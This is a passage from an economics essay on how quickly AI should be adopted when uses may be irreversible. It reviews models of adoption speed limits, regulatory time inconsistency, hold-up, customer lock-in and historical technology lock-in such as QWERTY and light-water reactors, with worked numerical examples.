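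If *q* is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better, however likely a disaster is. In this model, the only reason to adopt slowly is that some sectors could not go back.

Solving for *D* gives the damage threshold, which is the level of damage below which a sector should adopt:

*D* < *N* + (*r* − *G*) × [(*N* − *O*) / (*p* × *q*) − *O* / (*r* − *g*)]

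Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and when it does, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%.

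After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to 8%, and *p* is about 0.4%. At the lower growth rate, the new technology by then produces 100 for every 89 from the old one. The damage threshold is about 113, and only 3% of sectors are below it. Ten years later the threshold has reached about 216, and 29% of sectors should have adopted. The least dangerous sectors go first and the rest follow at a quickening pace as the fear of disaster recedes. The formula gives these paths for the two growth rates:

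| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster is worth having sooner, so its adoption starts earlier. From about year 22, though, it should be less widespread than the slower one, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. For a stuck sector whose net damage starts at 1 a year, the present value of that damage is 71 if the technology grows at 2.6% and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

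This result holds only if the damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, show that this is also true if the damage stays constant as the technology improves. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI grow with its abilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less obvious for the harm to pupils who stop doing their own homework.

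The recommended decades of delay depend on the formula's assumptions and are not a forecast. One assumption is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody gains by adopting it in the first year. The delay is also very sensitive to the chance that a sector cannot switch back. At the lower growth rate, adoption is complete after about 43 years if half the sectors cannot switch back, and after about 22 years if only one in ten cannot.

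Acemoglu and Lensman also calculate a tax on use that would correct firms' tendency to adopt too quickly. The tax is higher in sectors that are more likely to get stuck with the technology. A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption everywhere but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. This is a problem if the sectors that endanger others most have the least to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman then propose barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while leaving the others free to choose.

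### When people learn only by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the idea that society learns about a technology's harm while it waits to adopt it. He calls this "lab learning" because researchers would have to find the harm without releasing the technology. If people can discover the harm only by using AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery.

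In his model, a planner chooses how many of the possible uses of AI to adopt in a first period and then chooses again in a second. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second choice equals the share of uses adopted. Adopting every use is therefore certain to reveal the harm, while adopting a tenth of them has a 10% chance of revealing it. Suppose that full use brings benefits of 50 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 120. With a 45% chance that AI is harmful, the expected damage is 54, so a planner who did not expect to learn anything would adopt nothing.

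If adopters can go back freely, the planner should adopt everything at once. The first period brings an expected loss of 4. After that the planner knows the truth, and there is a 55% chance of another 50 in benefits, an expected gain of 27.5. If the news is bad, everyone stops. The plan is worth 23.5 in total, so the planner should accept the small expected loss in order to learn.

If adopters cannot go back, adopting everything at the start would be worth −8, because bad news would come too late to help. The planner's best option is to adopt about 44% of uses at first and the rest if no harm appears, but this is worth only about 2. Irreversibility removes nearly all the gain from learning through use. It can also slow a planner who favors adoption. With a 40% chance of harm, expected damage is 48, and a planner who could not learn would adopt everything immediately, while one who can learn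 would start with about 54% of uses and wait for news before adopting the rest.

Gans compares how each kind of learning changes early adoption, relative to a planner who will learn nothing:

| | Adopters can go back | Adopters cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows in use | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile, faster if it looks somewhat too risky |
| Harm shows in the laboratory | No change | Slower if AI looks worthwhile, no change if it looks too risky |

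The type of harm determines which row applies. Gans accepts that testing before release works for medicines and many physical products, but it works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. His argument is persuasive for such harms, and he mainly considers familiar ones such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. It is much less persuasive for a catastrophe, because early use might do damage that no later decision could stop.

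Gans also assumes a single planner, but notes that countries can learn from AI use elsewhere. A country that paused could still learn as long as others continued. But if every country relied on others to use AI first, there would be too little use to learn from.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that measures taken after harm occurs, particularly making firms liable for it, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But adopting quickly and correcting mistakes later works only if somebody is still able and willing to correct them.

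### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, an AI firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad for society. The firm learns which it is both by scaling up and by letting time pass. The two can interact, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used a system for a long time. The firm either captures more than its share of the gains or bears less than its share of the harm, so it is more willing to take risks than society is. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell how the firm is learning.

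The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only its own information, and makes that path a ceiling. The firm pays no tax below the ceiling and may go as slowly as it likes, but it may never go faster than the ceiling allows. The regulator revises the ceiling as evidence comes in. For claims handling, the limit might be a tenth of all claims in the first year and a third in the second. If inspectors found too many wrongful refusals, it would stay at a tenth.

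Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first (Theorem 1) is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm's way of learning and however large its appetite for risk. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of that plan. A firm that knows more can depart from the plan only by going slower than the limit. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, any reason that persuades it to hold back is an even stronger reason for society. On average, then, the firm's extra knowledge never leaves society worse off than under the regulator's plan.

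Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will want to keep to its policy. A regulator could add taxes or payments below the ceiling and still offer the same worst-case guarantee. But it would eventually want to revise them, because a different arrangement from then on would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator such a reason to revise it. The proof assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. Both results still hold if going slowly also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safer.

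The second theorem offers only limited reassurance, because the level of the technology can never fall in the model. The regulator can refuse further growth but cannot order a withdrawal, so the theorem does not show whether a government would carry out an announced shutdown after firms had invested.

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that it "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. What people learned is a fair point in favour of carrying on, but the absence of serious harm is weaker evidence. In the insurer's example, investing at once is worth −5 on average, yet half the time it ends well, with a gain of 40. A good outcome would therefore be common even if the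 gamble had been unwise.

### The cost of going back

In all three models of AI adoption, wider use means that more uses may be impossible to reverse. But in none of them does the cost of reversing a particular use grow as people build around it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector is as likely to be stuck with the technology on its first day of use as after 30 years. A stuck sector does more damage over time, but only because the technology has become more powerful. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out reversal altogether. Gans makes reversal either free or impossible and leaves the reason "unmodelled". He remarks, outside the model, that by the time a harm emerges, the design in use may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible.

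The insurer's stopping threshold rose from 40 to 65 after the first half of its investment and to 90 after the second. A fixed chance of being stuck cannot represent this gradual rise, or a later fall when chips wear out or a good substitute appears. If the cost of going back rose with each year of use, early adoption would have the extra drawback of making later bad news harder to act on. Other things equal, that would favour a slower start. How much slower would depend on how quickly the cost rose and how much of the harm people could discover without using the technology.

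What adopters built would matter, as well as how fast they built it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, *p* and *q* appear only multiplied together, so at any given moment, halving the chance that a sector gets stuck justifies as much adoption as halving the yearly chance of a disaster. A regulator that could do little about the danger of AI itself might still require insurers to keep some claims handlers in practice, or hospitals to have doctors do some examinations without AI. These measures would use up part of the savings from AI but keep it possible to go back to working without it.

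They would be most useful for harms that take a long time to show. A hospital can find out whether AI erodes its doctors' skill only by letting them rely on it, and by then the skill may be gone. Learning through use is therefore a poor argument for early adoption there, unless some of the doctors keep practicing without AI in the meantime. It is a good argument for an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, because wrongful refusals can come to light within weeks, before the insurer has dismissed any staff.

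## Why might a government fail to stop a technology after firms have invested in it?

An insurer that could still go back to human claims handlers may not want to, and then only a government can force it to. The government can announce in advance that it will shut the AI system down if it does too much harm. But the insurer may doubt this, because the government will weigh the decision differently once the insurer has spent its money. This is the problem of time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later.

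### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard example, in which society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, nobody would move in. But people also know that once enough of them live there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

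Kydland and Prescott stress that the official who approves the levees is not short-sighted and may weigh every future consequence correctly. But the official decides after the houses have gone up and has to take them as given. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. Such a policy ignores how expecting levees affects the decision to build. In their equations, the missing term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on society's welfare. A consistent policy is as good as the best plan only if one of these two effects is zero.

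A promise not to build levees would not solve the problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that people have seen governments help earlier flood victims and may not believe the promise. According to Kydland and Prescott, a law against building on the flood plain would work. Officials can enforce it before anyone has a house there to lose.

### The same game with AI

Suppose everyone knows from the start that the insurer's system will do harm of 60. The investment again costs 60 and brings benefits of 100. For simplicity, the insurer now receives all the benefits and other people suffer all the harm. The harm is above the starting threshold of 40, so the government announces that it will shut down any such system.

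If the insurer invests anyway, continuing is now worth 100 − 60 = 40 and stopping is worth only the salvage value of 10, so the government lets the system run. The insurer, which expected this, makes a profit of 40, and society ends up at −20 instead of 0. If the insurer could recover 50 of the 60 it invested, stopping would be worth more than continuing, and the government would carry out its threat. The insurer would then lose 10 by investing, so it would stay out.

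| | Salvage value 10 | Salvage value 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 40 | 40 |
| Value of stopping | 10 | 50 |
| Government's choice after the investment | Continue | Stop |
| Insurer's profit if it invests | 40 | −10 |
| Insurer's decision | Invest | Stay out |
| Result for society | −20 | 0 |

At this level of harm, the threat is credible whenever the salvage value is above 40. With a salvage value of 10, it is credible only if harm is above 90, so the problem arises when harm lies between 40 and 90.

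A government that deals with many insurers may have a reason to carry out its threat to shut down a system even when it loses by doing so. Shutting down the first system leaves society worse off by 30, but if that convinces two other insurers to stay out, society avoids two losses of 20, for a net gain of 10. This depends on the other insurers believing that the next government would do the same.

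But a binding commitment to stop can destroy value when the harm is unexpected. Suppose everyone expected harm of 20 and learned only after the investment that it was 60. A rule to stop at anything above 40 would destroy 30 units of value. It would also discourage insurers from investing, even though the project was worth 20 to society at the expected harm. A commitment to stop is therefore most useful against dangers that people can foresee before they invest.

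The flood plain also differs from the case of a single insurer because one house would not justify a levee. Suppose ten insurers can each make the investment, and the harm comes from the model they share, so it totals 420 regardless of how many use it. If four have invested, continuing is worth 400 − 420 = −20 and stopping is worth 40, so the government stops them. If five have invested, continuing is worth 80 and stopping is worth 50, so the government lets them continue. An insurer will therefore invest if it expects at least four others to do so, and stay out if it expects fewer. If all ten invest, society loses 20 overall.

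Karp and a co-author (2008) found a similar pattern in the regulation of greenhouse gases. When firms expect the government to set direct limits, they imitate each other's investments, and more than one outcome is possible. Market-based rules such as tradable permits remove that uncertainty. Predictions that AI will spread quickly may therefore make it harder to stop, because firms that believe them have less reason to fear a shutdown.

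### When the government favours the owners

So far the government has weighed everyone's gains and losses equally. Suppose instead that it gives the owners' gains and losses one and a half times as much weight. It then values continuing at 150 − *h* and stopping at 15, so it stops only if harm exceeds 135, rather than 90. If harm is 110, society should stop, but this government will continue.

Favouring owners also weakens shutdown threats that would otherwise have worked. With harm of 60 and a salvage value of 50, the government now values continuing at 150 − 60 = 90 and stopping at 75, so it would let the insurer continue. The insurer can therefore safely invest, and society again has a net loss of 20. Equipment that is easy to resell reduces the loss from a shutdown, but this doesn't help much if the government favours the owners.

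A government might weigh interests this way because firms lobby it or because it depends on AI spending for economic growth. In the United States, the number of firms lobbying on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. That count overstates AI lobbying because it covers science, computing and manufacturing as a whole. The report also notes that officials may have to rely on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do and how risky it is.

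Power plant owners resist strict climate policy and obstruct it for much the same reason. The Berlin School of Economics, introducing a survey of research by Angelika von Dulong and colleagues, notes that many plants will have to close before the end of their natural lives. Those plants become stranded assets, which are investments that lose most of their value because a rule or a market change ends their use.

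### Firms that refuse to prepare

Firms can also defeat a regulator by not investing. Many environmental rules work only if firms first spend money they cannot recover, for example on cleaner equipment. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, show that a firm may withhold this investment to force the regulator to drop the rule.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the harm of the insurer's existing system from 60 to 20, but would cost 10 and take a year to build. The government announces that systems without the safeguard must close in a year. If the insurer builds it, the system is worth 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 to society. If the insurer does nothing, closing the system is worth 10 to society and waiving the rule is worth 40, so the government waives the rule. The insurer saves 10, and society is 30 worse off than if the insurer had built the safeguard. AI companies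 could use the same tactic against a rule that requires them to be able to switch a system off safely.

Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax alone may not overcome this problem. A tax heavy enough to close unprepared firms gives the government the same reason to back down as a ban. Tradable permits can succeed. One explanation is that an unprepared firm can buy permits from firms that did prepare, so the regulator no longer has to choose between closing it and backing down. In Gersbach and Glazer's model, firms can all end up investing and the government enforces the rule, even if nobody trades a permit and the price is low. An idle permit market may therefore be a sign that the policy has worked. In *How to get firms to invest*, Gersbach (2002) later designed a system of taxes and subsidies that leads all firms to invest without the government having to collect the taxes or pay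 the subsidies.

Tradable permits suit pollution because inspectors can measure it and a ton from one factory does roughly the same damage as a ton from another. Wrongful refusals of insurance claims might come close to meeting both conditions, but the risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid does not. It might be easier to let firms trade the ability to do without AI. For example, if every insurer had to be able to handle a fifth of its claims by hand, one that had dismissed its staff could pay another to keep extra claims handlers on standby.

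### All or nothing

Policy can be pushed to extremes when a government may change its mind. *All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models an energy sector in which the government cares about lobbyists or its own revenue as well as society's welfare. Once firms have invested, the government wants to depart from the carbon tax it announced. Investors foresee this, and the government will keep to only two policies, either no carbon tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil energy.

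Roughly speaking, a moderate tax fails because investors respond to the tax they expect, not the one the government announces. If they expect the government to give in, they build, and their power stations become a reason for it to do so. If they expect a very high tax, they build nothing, and the government has no owners to placate. No assets become stranded in either case, although the prospect of stranding them produces the result. Similarly, in the insurer's game, the insurer either invests and continues or never invests, as long as everyone predicts the government correctly. A lack of expensive shutdowns therefore does not show that governments can easily order them.

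In this model, which extreme prevails depends on the lobbying power of the owners of land and fossil resources. Neither the government's need for revenue nor lobbying by energy firms makes a difference. PIK's *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019) gives Ottmar Edenhofer's explanation that wind turbines, solar plants and bioenergy need a lot of land and so raise rents, which gives landowners a reason to support climate policy. The AI counterparts may be owners of sites with good grid connections, who would gain from more data centres whichever company built them.

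In practice, investors do not know who will be in power. Hagen and Kollenbach (2025), in *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections*, get the same all-or-nothing result when investors can predict elections. When they cannot, some fossil investments become stranded if the party with the higher carbon tax wins unexpectedly. Suppose an opposition party counts the harm from the insurer's system double, at 120. It would value continuing at 100 − 120 = −20, so it would shut the system down and the insurer would lose 50. If the insurer gives that party a 30% chance of winning, its expected gain from investing is still 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = 13, so it invests. It would stay out only if it put that chance above about 44%.

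Hagen and Kollenbach also find that a government can use renewable energy subsidies to constrain its successor, because the mix of power plants it leaves behind affects the carbon tax the next government will want. Subsidies for AI could work similarly. Paying hospitals to rebuild their departments around AI would make it harder for the next government to remove the technology, while paying them to keep doctors practising without AI would make removal easier.

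Kalkuhl's co-author Jan Steckel told PIK that a tax on carbon-intensive investments would be less exposed to policy reversals than a tax on emissions. This is because a tax on investment, like the law against building on the flood plain, takes effect while the owner can still decide not to build. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also restricts new uses of AI before firms have built around them.

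### Customers who cannot leave

Customers also have difficulty making believable threats. An insurer that rents its model from an AI company can threaten to leave if the model causes harm, but the threat becomes less believable as the insurer builds more around the model. Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe how this affects safety in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

In one model, an AI company first decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring makes it more likely that evidence of harm will emerge, which the customer can use to get compensation and the regulator to impose a penalty. Lock-in reduces what the customer can do with that evidence. If the switching cost is *c*, the customer's means of redress shrink to 1/(1 + *c*) of what they would be with no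 switching cost, so a switching cost of 9 leaves a tenth.

A locked-in customer therefore monitors less. Less evidence emerges, so the AI company expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. It still provides the documentation buyers require, but no more. Burnat and Davidson call this combination of visible compliance and weak prevention "proxy compliance".

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% minus the company's prevention effort, and the chance of usable evidence is 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*), where *m* is the customer's monitoring and 0.2 is the minimum openness that buyers demand. Solving the model for several switching costs gives these results:

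| Switching cost | Independent audits | Monitoring | Prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.15 | 39 points | 21% |
| 1 | None | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| 9 | None | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Unlimited | None | 0 | 18 points | 42% |
| 1 | Strong | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

Lock-in makes AI more harmful as well as harder to stop. But even a customer who could switch for free would face a 21% chance of harm, because evidence would still be too scarce. Strong independent audits eliminate the harm at any switching cost, because they do not depend on the customer's ability to leave. Mandatory incident reports and liability for the harm itself also help make up for weak customers.

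Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and assume a single AI company, so competition cannot restrain it. They also warn that audits can become a formality if the auditor lacks independence or access. The order of cause and effect is plausible, but the size of the effect in real contracts is unknown.

### Capital that cannot leave

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that sunk investment instead strengthens the government. He called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. A mining company that can choose between several countries gets generous terms to open a mine. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine.

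An investment that makes it more costly for the government to close the system also makes the insurer easier to tax. Before the investment, a tax above 40 would deter the insurer from investing. Afterwards, the insurer will pay up to 90 rather than close and collect its salvage value of 10. The increase of 50 equals the sunk cost, which is also the amount by which the investment raises the stopping threshold.

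Kydland and Prescott also used patents as an example. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected the government to take what they had made would have less reason to invent. They would invest too little, whereas people on the flood plain invest too much because they expect the government to be generous.

Vernon's argument fits natural resources best. In 1971, during a wave of nationalisations, Chile took over the copper mines of two American companies. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no local allies, got none. In manufacturing, and especially in high technology, later researchers found much weaker evidence that companies lost bargaining power after investing. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign car makers when they were seeking to enter its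 market. Once the companies had built networks of local suppliers and customers, their power grew, and the prospect of further technology kept the government interested.

AI has features of both the copper mine and the car factory. The *World Development Report 2026* applies the obsolescing bargain to data centres and chip plants, which need large investments in one place. Once a company has built one, the host government can raise the company's taxes or renegotiate its access to land and power. But the report also notes that switching costs are high throughout the AI industry, so a company can credibly threaten to leave a country whose rules it dislikes.

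American states have begun to use this power. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta and Google risk losing exemptions that were to last for decades, because of a backlash against their facilities. Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026) reports that Virginia has approved the first statewide tax tied to data centres' electricity use but kept its much larger tax break. Washington State lawmakers have ended the tax break on replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. The governor now wants to end the last exemption for new data centres and make developers pay for the power they use, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026).

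These measures take a larger share of the proceeds and leave the data centres running. They show that states can impose costs on companies that have already built, but they are weak evidence that a state would order a shutdown. A state that comes to rely on the new revenue would have another reason not to order one.

### When each effect should win

Sunk investment makes it easier for a government to impose audits, safeguards or payments, as long as complying leaves the owner better off than closing. It also makes removing the system harder, because the benefits would be lost too. Suppose the government requires the insurer to keep trained claims handlers on standby, at a cost of 45. Before the investment, this would have wiped out the insurer's profit of 40, so it would not have invested. Afterwards, the insurer will accept the requirement, because complying leaves it with 55 and closing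 with only 10.

The decision also depends on how much weight the government gives the owners' benefits. If that weight is *w*, the government will stop the system when the harm exceeds 90*w*. With harm of 60, it will do so if *w* is below two thirds, as it may be when the owners are foreign and have few local allies. At a weight of zero, it would stop the system over any harm, even if the owners' benefits were far larger. Investment treaties are meant to prevent this. Horn and Tangerås (2021), in *Economics of International Investment Agreements*, count nearly 2,700 of them and show that compensation rules can, under certain conditions, prevent both overregulation and underinvestment.

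If the government had to pay the insurer's full loss of 90, it would stop the system only when harm exceeded 90, which is the right threshold. But the insurer would then have no reason to avoid investing in a system that caused harm of 60, or even 200, because it would recover its money whether or not the government stopped the system.

A government has more power over a company when it doesn't need the company's next investment. Chile could keep selling copper from a mine it had seized, but a country that seized a data centre would have outdated chips within a few years and would still need a supplier of new models. The company can also put its next servers somewhere else. This limits what a host government can demand, especially while the industry is growing quickly and most of its equipment has yet to be installed.

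Finally, a data centre's customers are often elsewhere. A county that closes such a data centre loses tax revenue and some jobs, but its own hospitals and insurers may be barely affected, which leaves the investor in a weak position. A national government that withdraws a model used by thousands of its own firms would strand what those firms have built, and they would join the AI company in resisting. Vernon's mine is therefore the better comparison for a dispute over a single site, and the flood plain for a nationwide withdrawal.

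## Which technologies became locked in, and was sunk investment the cause?

If firms resist losing what they have built around a technology, some past technologies should have stayed in use after people had good reason to leave them. Economists call a technology locked in when it stays in use because leaving it is costly, even if another choice would have been better at the start. They have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens. Sunk investment is one possible cause, but lock-in can also happen because a technology improves as more people use it, or because it is worth more when everyone uses the same one.

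### How early buyers can settle the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the standard model of lock-in. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment gives out, and pick whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment. A suits half the buyers and B suits the rest.

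Suppose each buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the technology that suits them and 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier buyer of the technology they choose. With six buyers, three suited to each technology, the order in which they arrive can greatly change the result.

| Technology that suits each buyer | Technology each buyer chooses |
|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | A, A, A, A, A, A |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | B, B, B, B, B, B |
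| A, B, A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B, A, B |

In the top row, B suits the fourth buyer, who would get 10 from it. But A would now give that buyer 7.5 + 3 = 10.5, so the buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the fifth buyer. Once either technology leads by three, all later buyers choose it. If buyers arrive in random order, there is a 25% chance that one technology gains this lead within the first three purchases and a 94% chance that one does within 21.

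A worse technology can win in a similar way. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers are alike, and the first would get 10 from A and 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten buyers who adopt it, and B's rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A, later buyers find A even better, and nobody ever tries B. A hundred buyers get a total of 1,450 from A but would have got 1,750 from B.

Somebody could get B started by paying early buyers to choose it. This would take about 90 in subsidies before anyone has adopted A, about 260 after 50 people have adopted it, and about 510 after 100. Sunk cost doesn't cause this increase, because the next buyer has spent nothing on either technology and just gets more from A (20) than from B (4). This kind of lock-in therefore lasts even when equipment wears out, whereas an insurer's stopping threshold falls when it has to replace its chips.

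Sunk investment plays a larger part in what Arthur considers the most common real case. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, describes technologies that people adopt for good reasons but that stop being the best choice when conditions change. By then, users and "ancillary machinery" have adapted to the technology, so better alternatives cannot get started. These adaptations are complementary investments. One of Arthur's examples is the programming language FORTRAN.

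### When persistence is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that economists were treating every lasting effect of an early choice as a failure of the market. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** the early choice has lasting effects, but it was as good as any other.
- **Second degree:** another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time.
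- **Third degree:** people knew of a better choice, or could have known, and had a workable way to make it, but did not.

If an insurer invests in a system when it expects harm of 20, and keeps the system after the estimate rises to 70, that is a second-degree case. If everyone knew from the start that the harm would be 60, and the government could have banned the system before anyone invested, the result is an avoidable mistake.

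Liebowitz and Margolis regard sunk investment alone as harmless. They classify it as first-degree path dependence when a firm keeps its old equipment because replacing it would cost more, as the mill owner with a steam-powered factory did in 1905.

They also doubt that avoidable mistakes are common, because somebody can usually profit from correcting them. In Arthur's second example, the owner of B could spend 90 on subsidies and recover it from later users, who together have far more to gain. Buyers may also choose B from the start if their benefit depends on how many people eventually use it and they all expect it to become popular.

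Their main example is the home video recorder. Sony introduced its Betamax format in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The rival VHS format, which had a larger cassette and could record for longer, went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977. It outsold Betamax within months, and by the middle of 1979 was outselling it by more than two to one. Betamax owners had already invested in machines and tapes, but most households had not yet bought a recorder, so the early buyers' investment did not tie those households to Betamax.

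Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding test for an avoidable mistake because they count the cost of organising a change as a real cost. If millions of users cannot agree to switch, their failure to do so may not count as an avoidable mistake. The argument also works best when the people who would gain from a change are buyers or owners. People harmed by pollution or disinformation may be too scattered to pay anyone to stop it.

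In any case, they are asking whether markets choose badly, not whether a technology is hard to leave. A choice that was sensible at the start can be as expensive to reverse as a bad one.

### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard to the inventor Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 so that its type bars would jam less often. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon found ways to avoid jams altogether, and some sold machines with more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

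David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used that layout from the beginning. Typists who had memorised the layout could not easily change, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. The typists' skill was therefore the sunk investment that mattered, and manufacturers adapted their machines to it. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take the new skill to another firm.

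August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard layout in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, the effort typists had already put into learning QWERTY cannot explain why it survived, because ten days is too short to deter retraining. David instead blames decentralised decisions. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout.

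The ten-day figure is hard to believe. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an article on an MIT website, reports that the 14 typists in a 1944 Navy study needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed. To make up those hours in ten eight-hour days, they would then have had to type 65% faster than their old speed. If they typed 20% faster, making up the time would take 260 hours of typing. If they typed 5% faster, it would take 1,040 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

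In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In a test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, typists who stayed with QWERTY always did better than those who retrained on Dvorak.

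Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing products and found no case in which they stayed with the worse one. But the participants did not spend years learning to use one of the products, so the study is better evidence about whether people can coordinate than about the effect of sunk investment in skills.

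David defended his account in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He has also argued that to judge the cost of lock-in, economists must compare the whole course of events, not just the end results, with what would have happened otherwise. This standard is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that QWERTY was a costly mistake.

Computer users can now change their keyboard layout in the settings, without waiting for an employer or a manufacturer, but very few do. Professional typists would have had good reason to switch on their own if the gain were anywhere near 20%, so the loss from staying with QWERTY is probably small. Skill with QWERTY is a sunk investment, but there is little evidence that it keeps people from using anything much better.

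### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Some other reactors use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite and gas. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water came to dominate even though specialists considered it inferior to other designs.

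The US Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, which needed a compact source of power. When electricity companies began ordering reactors, this design was already well ahead. American manufacturers then sold several early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but each plant added to their experience. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-graphite design for light water.

The Navy's spending was sunk, and the knowledge it produced was useful mainly for light-water reactors. But the electricity companies that ordered those reactors in the 1960s had not paid for that work and could choose another design. They chose light water because it was better developed, as in Arthur's model. Sunk investment became a barrier for them only after they built plants, because an owner cannot convert a light-water reactor into a heavy-water one.

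It is less clear that anyone knew of a better choice. A design that looks superior on paper may disappoint once engineers build it. Britain tried gas-cooled reactors for a long time, and one station, Dungeness B, was begun in 1965 but produced no electricity until 1983. Canada did better with heavy-water reactors and kept using them. Liebowitz and Margolis make a related objection to the claim that electric cars would have beaten petrol cars if inventors had worked on them throughout the 20th century, which is that nobody can know what that research would have found.

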